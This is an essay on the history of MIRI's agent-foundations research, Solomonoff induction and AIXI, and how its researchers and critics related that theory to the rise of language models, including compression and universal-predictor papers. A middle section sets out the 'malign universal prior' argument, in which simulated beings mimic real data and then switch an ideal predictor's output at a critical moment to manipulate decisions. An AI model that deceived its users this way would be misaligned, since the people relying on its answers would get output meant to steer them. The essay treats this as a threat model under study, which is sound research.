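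One reply cited work on versions of AIXI that can reason about a world containing other agents as powerful as themselves. nostalgebraist had not known of these results and accepted that they were relevant, but objected that they explain only why such an ideal agent is well designed, not whether a particular robot is. Another defence is that logical induction describes how a limited reasoner improves, and no longer treats rationality as an ideal to approach. This is a real difference from Solomonoff's theory, but the published algorithm still searches over all traders, which is why nostalgebraist had included logical induction in the criticism.

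The criticism seems overstated as a judgment of the theory's value, since a rule that nobody can follow may still expose a mistake, as the example of the digit of π shows. It is much more convincing as an objection to using the theory to guide design, and MIRI's own account of the theory's purpose only partly avoids that objection. Soares said that nobody needed to run the ideal algorithms because they were meant to supply concepts, but he expected those concepts to help engineers build practical systems later.

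### The reviewers and Soares's answers

Twelve anonymous reviewers, four of them Open Philanthropy's technical advisors and eight from outside, read MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016. Several doubted that the work would apply to real AI. One expected future agents to reason heuristically, using logic when it helps but not relying on proofs, and added that people might also create "tool AIs that aren't agents at all". A plain language model is closer to such a tool than to MIRI's picture of an agent, so MIRI could have considered this possibility in 2016, although the reviewer did not mention language.

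Soares agreed that practical systems would rely on heuristics and would almost certainly not be based on logic. But he argued that heuristics that approximate a failing method will probably fail too. He thought the research was about equally valuable whether people used an AI as an agent or as a tool. In this reply he treated the distinction as a question about safety and did not discuss the possibility that tools might be easier to build and so arrive first.

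Other reviewers objected to the focus on the very long run. An algorithm that is eventually right may be badly overconfident in the meantime, and an algorithm can miss some patterns and still be safe if its confidence matches its accuracy. One reviewer preferred research like the work on Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method that systematically overestimates the value of its options. Researchers had found a way to correct this flaw and used it to improve the performance of neural networks. Soares also thought this was a good direction, but he expected ordinary machine learning researchers to pursue it without MIRI's help.

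When a reviewer complained that one algorithm ran through all possible proofs and would take exponential time, Soares replied that MIRI was "not looking for practical algorithms". MIRI had started from uncomputable methods like Solomonoff induction and was "working inwards", so even a hopelessly slow algorithm counted as progress if it was computable.

In an email that Soares published with his replies, Yudkowsky described the same order of work for AI safety in general. Researchers would first recognise a problem, then solve it assuming unlimited computing power, and only much later find a version that worked with the machine learning techniques of the time. He expected simple core ideas to carry over and complicated mathematics to be dropped. The plan did not require him to guess which techniques would be in use by then.

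In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published an assessment of MIRI's work on highly reliable agent designs. He gave it a roughly 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it matured and little other safety research existed. Taking other research into account, he lowered this to about 10 per cent. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete theory of ideal reasoning to predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. He thought AIXI and Solomonoff induction were especially telling examples because they were so close to MIRI's work and had been applied so little.

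Dewey considered a neural network that learns to predict its future inputs. He wrote that one might, in theory, describe such a network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. But he thought the two ways of thinking were so different that the description might not help anyone understand how the network works or how it might fail. Dewey, a critic of MIRI's approach, wrote this a year before OpenAI's first GPT, and his point is close to the later debate about language models. He was discussing the theory's usefulness, though, and did not predict that such networks would become the main route to powerful AI.

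He thought there was about a 75 per cent chance that training AI systems to reason as people do, from human examples and feedback, was the more promising direction. He still wanted MIRI's work to continue at about its existing scale, partly because so few others would do it.

Soares replied that AIXI had limited influence partly because it combined ideas that the field already used, such as preferring simplicity and searching through possible actions. He thought probability theory was a better example of what basic theory could do. Few people try to build a perfect Bayesian reasoner, but probability theory helps researchers analyse many different systems, and he hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would one day do the same. In 2017 this was still a hope, and Dewey complained that he could find no evidence for it in the systems of the time.

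In his answers to the reviewers, Soares had already described what he thought was the underlying disagreement. Both sides expected that, by default, people would not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. Soares was more pessimistic than Open Philanthropy's advisors about aligning such systems without that understanding, and more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of powerful AI came first. He compared this change to the earlier shift from expert systems, which follow rules written by hand, to deep learning. Someone who hoped to bring about such a change would have less use for a detailed forecast of where current methods were likely to lead than for a theory of what to build instead.

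## What MIRI expected of future AI, and what it said after language models succeeded

MIRI's researchers hoped to influence which kind of powerful AI came first, but they published few forecasts of which kind it would be. In a July 2015 essay explaining their choice of problems, Soares wrote that they concentrated on the possibility that the first smarter-than-human machine would be software built from scratch rather than a brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular human brain. He thought it would be hard to copy a whole brain before somebody worked out its algorithms and used them in ordinary software. Even so, he found it "quite plausible" that early superintelligent systems would not be human-designed software.

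Soares wrote that MIRI did "not further discriminate between different types of AI software systems," and he made no strong claim about how soon they would become superintelligent. His reason was that people have a poor record of predicting long-term trends in technology, but have sometimes worked out the theory of a subject decades before anyone needed it. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for example, developed a theory of computation that proved useful once computers existed. MIRI therefore hired people for their ability in mathematics and computer science, not for skill in forecasting.

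Soares was just as cautious about dates. In 2016 he told donors that smarter-than-human AI could be 15 years away or 150. He had also set MIRI what he called a very ambitious goal for 2020, the year OpenAI went on to present GPT-3. The goal was a "fully naturalized AIXI", a version of Hutter's ideal agent that could reason about a world containing itself.

Yudkowsky had written more specifically about self-modification in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He expected that an AI able to improve its own code might advance very quickly, and that a safe one would have to keep its goals intact through many rewrites. The 2014 agenda includes this concern as the problem of how an agent can trust a smarter successor.

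By 2016, self-modification was less prominent in MIRI's stated reasons. An Open Philanthropy reviewer guessed that MIRI studied ideal reasoning because it expected most self-modifying agents to rewrite themselves until they fit the correct theory. Soares replied that this was fairly plausible but not high on his list of concerns. He worried more that an advanced system would have reasons to correct its own irrationalities, and that a safety measure relying on one of them might then stop working. He added that he and his colleagues mostly did not choose problems by imagining a disaster and reasoning backwards from it.

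In the same replies, he said he did not expect advanced systems to be based on logic. He explained that MIRI's papers so often use agents that prove theorems because logic already had a notation for claims such as "this program outputs 7". His view on logic is hardly a forecast, since it leaves open neural networks, probabilistic programs and many other designs.

### Neural networks: doubt and dislike

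Critics often say that MIRI was wrong about neural networks. They may mean that its researchers doubted networks would ever become generally intelligent, or that its researchers wanted people to build AI from something easier to understand. Someone can want understandable designs and still be sure that networks will work.

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky mostly described the kind of AI he wanted. He complained that users of neural networks cannot tell how the networks reach their decisions, and that the people who had spent decades improving them had not been thinking about long-term AI safety. He thought the most powerful techniques of the time were basically unsuited to a machine whose goals had to stay fixed while it improved itself.

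*Failure By Analogy*, an essay he published online that year, expresses more doubt. He mocked the hope that a network would turn out intelligent because it was parallel and densely connected like the brain. He argued that two things that share one property need not share another, so the network might lack whatever makes a brain intelligent. This is a sound objection to a bad argument, but it doesn't show that networks will fail. Networks had also achieved little at the time. Branwen later recalled that even Schmidhuber, who promoted his laboratory's networks energetically, could then cite nothing better than their success in recognising simple handwritten digits.

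The 2016 agenda is about making systems like these safe. Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem with what they call a parable, in which the US army trains a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well, because all the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, and it has learned to measure brightness. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that would detect that it had never seen a Soviet tank under cloud and ask for guidance. In one existing method, the learner keeps every rule that fits the data and answers only when all of them agree. Efficient versions existed only for very simple kinds of rule, and they proposed trying to extend the method to neural networks. They criticized neural networks for being overconfident and hard to inspect, but those flaws are no reason to expect networks to stay weak.

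### Cannell's criticism in 2015

The best early record of the disagreement is in the comments on the copy of Soares's essay on LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded. Jacob Cannell, a regular contributor who expected AI to resemble the brain, argued there that MIRI was following an older style of computer science that sought exact solutions. He compared machine learning to computer graphics, where everything is an approximation, the best programs combine a huge number of special tricks, and people judge a new technique by trying it.

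Cannell also thought that imagining unlimited computing power could make a problem harder to solve. A program with no limits will model the whole world far into the future, and its designer then has to define a goal over that model. A child, by contrast, begins with a small model and simple wants, and the two develop together. Soares replied that anyone with too much computing power can leave some of it unused. Kaj Sotala, a researcher who had published with MIRI, thought this reply missed the point, because assuming unlimited computing power could still direct people's attention to the wrong questions.

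His example was the problem of a diamond-making machine whose model of physics changes. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it can use a single true model of the world, and this naturally raises the question of what happens if that model contains no carbon atoms. A machine with limited computing power would keep several models at once, some coarse and some fine, and switch between them as needed. Its designers would have to make sure that "carbon atom" in the coarse model matched the right arrangement of particles in the fine one. Sotala expected ordinary AI researchers to solve this as a matter of course, since no general AI could work without a solution.

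Soares said that the builders of expert systems in the 1970s could also have claimed that the world was too messy for anything but special rules. They would have been wrong, he argued, because Judea Pearl and others worked out how to reason with networks of probabilities, which replaced a whole class of improvised methods. He thought AI still lacked several tools of that importance. Cannell answered that Pearl's methods had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis. Handwritten rules had continued to dominate robotics, vision and speech recognition for decades, and neural networks were finally displacing them.

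Soares asked Cannell to imagine meeting a programmer from the future who knew how to build a general AI. Soares strongly expected that this programmer could explain how the system builds its model of the world, and could even explain step by step how it discovered general relativity. He wondered whether Cannell expected the programmer to say instead, "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time".

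The developer of a language model could say something quite close to that today, so Soares had described the outcome fairly well, though neither he nor Cannell held that view. Cannell expected the programmer to know in detail what the circuits were doing and to be able to point to the last change in the system's goals. He was right that networks would win but too hopeful about how well people would understand them.

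Cannell also did not name text prediction as the route to AI. He concluded from the brain's efficiency that successful AI would probably be artificial brains. By his figures, the brain runs on 10 watts and performs about 10,000 times fewer switching operations per second than a 2015 graphics chip. He proposed raising populations of artificial brains in simulated worlds, without letting them know they had creators, and breeding from those that turned out to be kind. This plan depended on controlling what the machines knew, whereas pretraining a language model on web text gives it a lot of information about people and AI. He came closer to anticipating language models when he suggested that one likely result would be "partial uploads", networks trained by imitation to resemble a particular human.

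Cannell thought that LessWrong readers overrated the ideal theory. He found many references to AIXI on the site and only one on a large machine learning forum. He was in a minority, though. Another commenter, who also criticised MIRI's methods, wrote that he knew of nobody who sincerely believed that superintelligent AI built from deep neural networks was imminent.

### Predictors as tools

MIRI's researchers several times considered systems that only predict or answer questions. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, objected that the institute assumed powerful AI would be an agent. He proposed a "tool" that would work like a route planner, calculating the best options and displaying them for a person to accept or reject. Yudkowsky replied that a machine that drafts plans for people to follow still needs a standard for what makes a plan good, so building it safely requires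 much of the same expertise as building a safe agent. They debated whether such a tool would be safe and did not settle whether engineers would find tools easier to build than agents.

In a 2015 note on reducing alignment to predicting human behaviour, Soares also treats a predictor as a tool. If a machine could reliably predict what a careful person would do after long thought, its operators could ask for that prediction and act on it. He does not discuss how likely anyone was to build such a machine.

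The second topic of the 2016 agenda is how to train machine learning systems to imitate people at difficult tasks. The appeal was again safety. Writing down everything people value looked impossibly hard, but a system told to do what a trusted person would have done with time to think might be both safe and useful. Taylor and colleagues credit much of this reasoning to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked outside MIRI and often discussed its research problems with its staff.

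In the task they described, a system receives a question in ordinary language on each round and has to write the answer a particular person would give. It can learn from a large collection of questions that this person has already answered. Apart from the restriction to one person, this describes a chatbot trained on examples of good answers.

They considered adversarial training and variational autoencoders, but did not propose the simpler method used today, which is to train a network to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to distinguish the first network's answers from the human's, and the first is trained to fool it. They pointed out that if the second network could judge grammar but not content, the first would learn to write grammatical nonsense. A variational autoencoder learns to compress examples into short codes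 and generate new ones from such codes. The four recent successes listed in their introduction all involve images or games: captioning photographs, playing Atari, playing Go, and learning a visual concept from a single example.

The agenda also comes closer than the other documents to making a forecast about prediction. Taylor and colleagues doubted that imitation would extend to hard tasks, such as designing a new type of jet engine or answering questions in advanced mathematics. To imitate an engineer, a machine might have to learn a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which "might be significantly more difficult" than learning engineering directly. They hedged this claim and asked for more research. But on this view, a developer who wanted a capable machine would have had little reason to start by imitating people.

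The agenda assumes algorithms "qualitatively similar to modern machine learning techniques", made much more capable. Answering questions from donors that autumn, a MIRI researcher said that the agenda was based on a relatively pessimistic scenario, in which general AI might arrive soon and rest on methods not much more principled than deep learning. MIRI therefore treated something like today's technology as a real possibility in 2016 and planned research for it, but the plan did not single out networks trained to predict text.

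### When the predictor is the danger

Christiano also gave a reason to fear a perfect predictor, arguing in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior, Solomonoff's weighting of all programs, might be "malign". Some short programs simulate a whole universe with simple laws of physics, and intelligent beings could evolve in such a universe. They might work out that somebody elsewhere is using the universal prior to make important decisions, and that the output of their own universe counts as one of its hypotheses. They could then make that output match the real data for a long time, so that the data would not rule out their program, and change it at a critical moment to influence the decision.

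A program that describes a whole universe can compete with an honest explanation of the data, because the honest program also has to describe a universe, ours, and then specify where in it the data come from, such as one camera on one planet. The manipulators can choose a place for their output that is very easy to describe. Suppose, with invented figures, that either set of physical laws takes 300 bits, the camera's position takes 200, and the manipulators' chosen place takes 150. Their program is then 50 bits shorter and starts with about a million billion times the weight of the honest one. That ratio stays the same as long as both programs predict the data correctly. The manipulators would lose some of this advantage because they have to guess which predictor to target, and nobody knows the real figures.

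The convergence theorem for Solomonoff induction does not rule this out, because a manipulator may need only one bad prediction at the right time.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* grew out of conversations with Christiano and with Scott Garrabrant and Andrew Critch of MIRI. It shows why this would matter in practice. In its example, a person will sit in a sealed room, think for a year, and then write an answer. People outside ask an ideal predictor for the answer now instead of waiting a year. Soares had mentioned this use of a predictor in his note. If the predictor gives most of its weight to the manipulators' program, the people outside will receive an answer that the manipulators wrote.

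Mark Xu set out this argument at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, and abramdemski was still listing variations of it in February 2026, in *Malign Prior Arguments*. nostalgebraist raised a doubt in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The beings inside a program can use only as much computation as that program does, yet to control the predictor, which runs every program, they have to understand it. A reply in the same discussion accepted that a malign program must use a more efficient method than the predictor it attacks, but pointed out that methods of solving the same problem very often differ in efficiency, and that one can know how a slow method will behave without running it.

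Cole Wyeth instead objected that if an ideal reasoner concludes it is probably inside somebody's simulation, perhaps people should conclude the same, and the prediction would then be correct reasoning rather than an attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth reported moving some way towards Christiano's side.

Christiano's argument that a predictor could be dangerous applies directly only to the uncomputable ideal. No neural network runs all programs, so showing that a trained one contains anything similar would take a separate argument. But his argument made ideal prediction look less harmless than before. People at MIRI who took it seriously saw better predictors as something else that needed a safety theory, which gave them no reason to ask whether ordinary text predictors were about to become powerful.

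### Yudkowsky on GPT-3 and GPT-4

MIRI's researchers had to be more definite once language models existed. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the future of AI in a long written debate that MIRI published. Christiano did not feel that GPT-3 lacked any "core of generality". He expected larger networks of the same type, trained in known ways and given extra computation when answering, to keep improving at proving theorems, learning new skills and doing AI research. He thought they would reach only a crude level in five years. He gave perhaps a 10 per cent chance that by then a system would visibly be on course to improve itself, though slowly and with the judgment of a rather dim child.

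Christiano's impression was that Yudkowsky thought this unlikely unless somebody added a missing ingredient. Yudkowsky mostly declined to make predictions. He considered the future too hard to predict, and said he would not be surprised if the final stage of AI development began in 2022 and ended by 2024.

Yudkowsky did guess that GPT-3, given how well it wrote, must already contain enough understanding to translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker. He thought about 170 billion weights were probably sufficient, but that researchers lacked a training objective that would bring the ability out. He suspected that going beyond GPT-3 in other ways might require changes to the design. So by 2021 he accepted that a network could gain a good deal of understanding from predicting text, but he doubted whether more of the same, which people in these debates called "stacking more layers",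 would lead all the way to general intelligence.

He gave up part of that doubt in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He recalled having said that adding layers to transformers would not lead all the way to general AI, and continued, "GPT-4 is past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us". Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, and he said yes.

MIRI's official position had been to make no distinction between kinds of AI software, but its founder, Yudkowsky, evidently had privately expected large transformers to stall. His admission doesn't show when he formed that expectation. It is good evidence of his views between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but weaker evidence of his views in 2014, three years before researchers at Google introduced the transformer.

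After GPT-4, Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, also conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted AI would become this skilled with language before it could match people in general scientific ability. He called this a reason to revise some of their models of AI. But he rejected the common claim that MIRI's case for danger had depended on machines being bad at language. He said its researchers had always expected a superintelligent machine to understand what people wanted, and that the hard part was making it pursue the same goals.

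### What a text predictor has to know

In April 2023 Yudkowsky argued in a short essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, against the idea that training on human writing limits a network to the intelligence of the writers. He asked readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet. That text includes the results sections of scientific papers. The scientists only had to run their experiments and write down what happened, but the predictor has to guess the results.

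Yudkowsky's most extreme example uses hashes. A hash is a string of characters that a computer can easily calculate from a piece of text, but nobody can practically recover the text from the hash. Some web pages list a hash followed by the text it came from. Whoever made the page calculated the hash from the text, but a predictor gets the hash first, so to predict the text well it would have to recover the text from the hash. He concluded that predicting human text perfectly is much harder than being a human who writes it. He also thought it would be surprising if networks trained on this harder task ended up thinking as people do.

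The point follows from log loss, which keeps rewarding a predictor for knowing more even when it already knows as much as the person who wrote the text. But this describes the task, and we can infer little from it about how far a given network will get. Real language models don't break hashes, and Yudkowsky accepted that GPT-4 was still less intelligent than people in many ways. A perfect predictor would also reproduce the writers' mistakes, whatever else it knew.

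The 2016 agenda, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, starts from nearly the same premise. It suggests that imitating an engineer might be harder than engineering, since the imitator has to model the engineer as well as the engine, and it treats this difficulty as a reason to doubt that imitation would be practical. By 2023 Yudkowsky was using the difficulty of predicting people as a reason to expect that predictors could surpass them. The premise is compatible with both conclusions, because a network may fail at a hard training task or may be forced to learn a great deal from it. Someone who had drawn the second conclusion in 2016 would have had a reason to watch text predictors closely.

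Yudkowsky and Soares made their general case to the public in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the book gives the basic argument for danger, tells a story of how a disaster might happen, and discusses what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as predicting the world and steering it, which is close to the division inside AIXI. They also say that engineers grow a modern AI by training it rather than designing its thinking piece by piece.

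The title's claim is about superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques. In 2015 Soares wanted results that would hold whatever kind of software came first. Ten years later he and Yudkowsky were warning about one broad family of methods. The opacity of those methods, which Yudkowsky had complained about in 2008, was central to the warning.

### The critics' explanations

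Cannell was harsher in 2023. He blamed "groupthink" against neural networks among Yudkowsky, MIRI and the readers of LessWrong, who he thought took their beliefs about AI from Yudkowsky's old essays when they should have been reading deep learning research. He also answered the defence that MIRI had only considered other designs safer, arguing that their greater safety was of little use if they never had a chance of arriving first.

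He said that his own view had changed sometime between 2010 and 2014, when he realised that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error, was a reasonable approximation of Bayesian inference. He also realised that it rarely gets stuck on a poor solution in very large networks, although researchers had long feared it would. These points are a much better basis for a forecast than Solomonoff's theory, because they concern a method that people could run.

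Branwen defended Yudkowsky on part of the charge. He wrote that Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks could work, and had always mainly objected that nobody could see inside them well enough to trust them with great power. That objection still stood in 2023, when specialists who study the inside of networks said openly that they did not know how these systems worked. Yudkowsky was wrong about timing, but Branwen thought almost everyone except Legg had made the same mistake. Branwen credited his own change of mind to following the research closely and collecting examples of networks that improved as they grew.

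Branwen's defence is convincing about the writing of 2008, but Yudkowsky said in the interview with Fridman that he had expected transformers to stop short of general AI, which is a belief about what they can do as well as about dates. Cannell's explanation, groupthink, may account for LessWrong but fits the 2016 agenda less well. The agenda cites a lot of then-current deep learning research, which Taylor and her co-authors had clearly read. They still didn't single out text prediction, and neither did most people who worked on deep learning at the time.

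MIRI started from a theory of learning from data, so the criticism is less careful when it compares MIRI's papers to Cyc, the long project to write human knowledge into a machine as logical statements. Yudkowsky had criticised Cyc for years. At most, MIRI shared with Cyc's builders the hope that the core of intelligence would be something people could read.

The pseudonymous writer Janus offered a different explanation in the September 2022 essay *Simulators*. Janus argued that GPT-3 did not fit well into any of the types of AI that people who worried about AI had inherited. An agent pursues goals, an oracle answers questions, a genie carries out commands, and a tool does a limited job for its user. When asked to continue a story, GPT-3 can write the words of a general planning an attack and then those of a clerk who wants to go home, without pursuing either character's goal. Janus called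 such a system a simulator and the characters simulacra. Janus also remarked that people had thought hard about where reinforcement learning would lead if pushed to its limit, but surprisingly little about where self-supervised learning would.

That remark fits MIRI's documents well. The 2014 agenda is about agents throughout, and Soares treated even a question-and-answer box as a reward problem. But Taylor and colleagues had the terms to describe a plain predictor. They say that a system "has beliefs" if it can make predictions about a complex domain, and that it "has goals" if it is optimising some objective, so a system can have beliefs without goals. They did not make such a system a subject of research.

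Janus and Yudkowsky agree on more than their titles suggest, since both hold that the network is distinct from the people whose words it produces. Janus mainly wanted researchers to study what the characters in the text would do, while Yudkowsky was more concerned with what kind of mind could play them all. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to turn these networks into systems that carry out long tasks, and the old word "agent" describes many of them better than it did GPT-3.

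## Whether the theory could have supported a forecast of language models

By 2014 Solomonoff's theory was fifty years old, and anyone at MIRI could have tried to draw a forecast from it. The forecast would have been that a large network trained to predict human text would be among the first broadly capable AI systems. To get there from the mathematics, a forecaster needed five premises:

1. Predicting human text as well as possible requires broad competence.
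2. The text that people have already written holds enough information to teach that competence.
3. Some affordable learning method gets close enough to ideal prediction.
4. As log loss falls, a network gains general skills and not only better spelling and style.
5. Developers can turn a good predictor into a system that acts.

The forecast fails if any of these claims is false. Solomonoff and Hutter's work strongly supports the claim about competence but supports the others much less.

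### What perfect prediction of text would require

If human writing comes from a computable source, Solomonoff's predictor approaches the true probabilities of what people write next, including after a question about contract law or a half-finished proof. Mahoney applied this reasoning to conversation in 1999. In 2011 Ronan Collobert and his colleagues, who worked on neural networks for language, saw a gap of 0.2 bits per character between simple statistical models of English and the people who had guessed letters in Shannon's experiment. They asked whether a program could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" from that gap.

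In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about GPT-3, Gwern Branwen quotes their question and describes what a network learns as its loss falls. A network that has learned nothing has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning words and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the sentences the network generates start to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 bits they can pass for human writing for a few lines. Branwen estimates that people's loss is about 0.7 bits per character.

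The remaining mistakes show a lack of understanding, such as when a character dies and is alive again ten sentences later. Each adds very little to a model's average loss per character. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", guessing at random between "he" and "she" adds one bit of loss, which is less than 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. A predictor therefore has to get many small things right to close the last part of the gap.

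This premise was well supported by 2016, and nothing since has weakened it. But it concerns a perfect predictor. Branwen admits that he could find no flaw in the argument's logic but was never convinced, because it felt "too much like a magic trick". He compared it with AIXI and other algorithms that solve AI on paper but would need a computer larger than the universe. Only the results persuaded Branwen, who became one of the best-known advocates of larger language models.

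### Whether people had written enough

Given the complexity of a source, Solomonoff's error bound shows how much data is enough for an ideal predictor to predict it well. Suppose the shortest program for the probabilities of human text is a billion bits long, which is an invented figure. An ideal predictor reading the text bit by bit would then, on average, give probabilities that are off by 0.1 or more for at most about 35 billion bits. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens come to roughly ten trillion bits of raw text, far more than the ideal predictor would need. If the program were a thousand times longer, the bound would allow such errors at every bit of GPT-3's training text. Nobody knows the real length, and a neural network may need far more data than an ideal predictor.

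One reason for doubt that Branwen lists is that the task might have required more text than exists. Sentences that careful reasoning helps to predict are rare, and a network might need petabytes of text before they affected its training much. Some evidence from before 2016 was encouraging. Branwen cites work on language from 2001 and 2007 as early examples of a pattern in which the best method on a large dataset differs from the best method on a small one. But these studies didn't show that a network could learn to reason from text.

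A shortage of text did not limit models of GPT-3's generation, since GPT-3 had gone through only about half of its text collection when its training ended.

### Language models as compressors

For the premise about learning, the theory defined perfect prediction but gave no method that anyone could run. By 2016 Sutskever and others had trained recurrent networks, which read text one symbol at a time, to write fairly readable English. Branwen thinks these networks would probably have worked at a much larger scale, and that the transformer mostly made training more efficient. If so, a good enough method already existed in 2016, but nobody had results showing that it was good enough.

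The best-known evidence since then comes from Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, and Hutter and Veness were among them. They used the predictions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, to compress four files by arithmetic coding. The files held a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches, recorded speech and random data. Chinchilla had learned almost entirely from text, and its weights did not change during the test. It could read only a short stretch at a time, so they cut each file into pieces of 2,048 bytes.

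The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The conventional programs had the advantage of working on whole files.

| Compressor | Text | Speech | Images | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 36.4 | 70.7 | 100.0 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 57.9 | 100.0 |
| PNG, made for images | 42.9 | 32.2 | 58.5 | 100.0 |
| FLAC, made for sound | 89.5 | 30.9 | 61.9 | 107.8 |
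| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 21.0 | 48.0 | 100.8 |
| Chinchilla 70B, counting its weights | 14,008.3 | 14,021.0 | 14,048.0 | 14,100.8 |

The paper's abstract gives better figures for Chinchilla than its table does, 43.4 per cent for images and 16.4 per cent for speech. On either set of figures, Chinchilla, a model trained on text, compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. The text result is less impressive, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia.

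The last row counts the program as well as the compressed file, as the Hutter Prize does. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 GB, so the total is about 140 times the size of the original file. Chinchilla saves 14.7 more bytes than LZMA2 on every 100 bytes of text, so it would have to compress about 950 GB of similar text to save as many bytes as its weights take up. Delétang and colleagues also trained small transformers of different sizes and found that each dataset has a best model size, beyond which extra weights add more bytes than they save.

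With its weights counted, Chinchilla fails completely as a short description of a one-gigabyte file. The figures without the weights are a fairer test of whether training on text produces a general predictor, because the weights hold what the model learned before it was given the file. These figures show that the network picked up regularities in pictures and sound within 2,048 bytes. They can't show how close it came to the ideal, because nobody knows the length of the shortest program that prints any of these files.

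### Networks trained on random programs

A more direct way to approximate the universal prior is to train a network on samples from it. The prior is the distribution of a universal computer's output when its input is random bits, so running random programs and collecting their output produces such samples. A network that learns to predict these samples well will make predictions close to the prior's.

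Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried this with a programming language of seven instructions, designed so that every random program would run. Each program could take up to 1,000 steps and print up to 256 symbols. They proved that with enough samples a network would converge on this limited version of the prior, and that raising the limits would bring the limited version closer to the real prior. The proof assumes that the network can represent the right probabilities and that training will find them. They call these assumptions unrealistic, and a forecaster in 2016 would have wanted to know whether they held.

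Their experiments give some idea of what happens in practice. They trained five types of network, each in three sizes, and larger ones generally predicted better. On a simpler kind of data, the largest transformer came very close to matching context tree weighting, which is the best possible predictor for that data. But transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training. Training on random programs improved transformers' accuracy only a little on other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

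*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) extended the idea to real data. After training on the output of random computations, a model learned faster from real data and generalised better. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a generator produces programs in a similar small language, and a second model learns from their output.

These experiments make it more plausible that ordinary networks can learn very general methods of prediction. Their relevance to language models is indirect, because a random program is extremely unlikely to print anything like a newspaper. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that human text suits human tasks much better than the output of random programs does. They also suggest that a language model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt could be a sign that it roughly approximates Solomonoff induction, though they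 present this as a possible argument, not a result.

### What the claimed proof assumes

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to have proved the connection. They describe a family of programs that print a given text x and then continue it. Each program contains a trained language model, x compressed with that model, the number of decoding steps, and a random seed for the continuation. They define M̄(x) as the sum of 2^(−program length) over all seeds.

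Solomonoff's sum also includes all these programs, so M̄(x) cannot exceed M(x). A better model compresses x into fewer bits, which makes the programs shorter and raises M̄(x). These steps are sound, but they are not enough to establish the conclusion.

They leave the model's weights out of the program length by building them into the universal machine, so the machine starts with everything the model learned in training. This is allowed because the theorems hold for every universal machine. On an ordinary machine, though, every program in the family would be about 1.12 trillion bits longer (70 billion weights at 16 bits each), and its contribution to the sum would shrink by a factor of 2 to the power of 1.12 trillion.

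Wan and Mei also treat M̄, a rising lower bound on M, as if it were an approximation of M. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, object that M̄ can rise while most of M still comes from other programs. M̄'s predictions can then differ greatly from M's. Suppose M gives 0.08 to a text followed by a 1 and 0.02 to the same text followed by a 0, so that it predicts a 1 with probability 0.8. If M̄ gives 0.01 and 0.02, neither value exceeds M's, yet M̄ predicts a 1 with probability of only one third. According to Zenil and colleagues, a later version of Wan and Mei's work openly assumes that M̄ is close to M.

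The theorem about next-token prediction depends entirely on that assumption. The compressed length of a text is essentially minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, so dividing M̄ for the longer text by M̄ for the shorter one gives the model's prediction, apart from a factor that cancels out. The equation holds for any model, even one that gives every token the same probability.

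Young's point that Solomonoff induction reads a single sequence, while developers train on a collection of texts, also counts against this proof.

Wan and Mei used their theory to recommend filling a model's prompt with examples for which the model gives the right answer a low probability. This improved the classification of spam, emotions and news, especially with small models. But someone who knew nothing about Solomonoff could also expect a learner to gain more from examples it finds hard.

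### A test against a simple code

Zenil and colleagues argue that the training objective alone cannot produce Solomonoff induction. If the data come from a source P and the model's probabilities are Q, the average log loss is

H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the source, which the model cannot change. D(P‖Q) measures how far the model is from the source, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Training therefore adjusts a network to match whatever data it receives. The formula gives short programs no extra weight, so any bias a network has towards simple explanations must come from its design, the training method or the choice of data. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn something like Solomonoff induction in this way.

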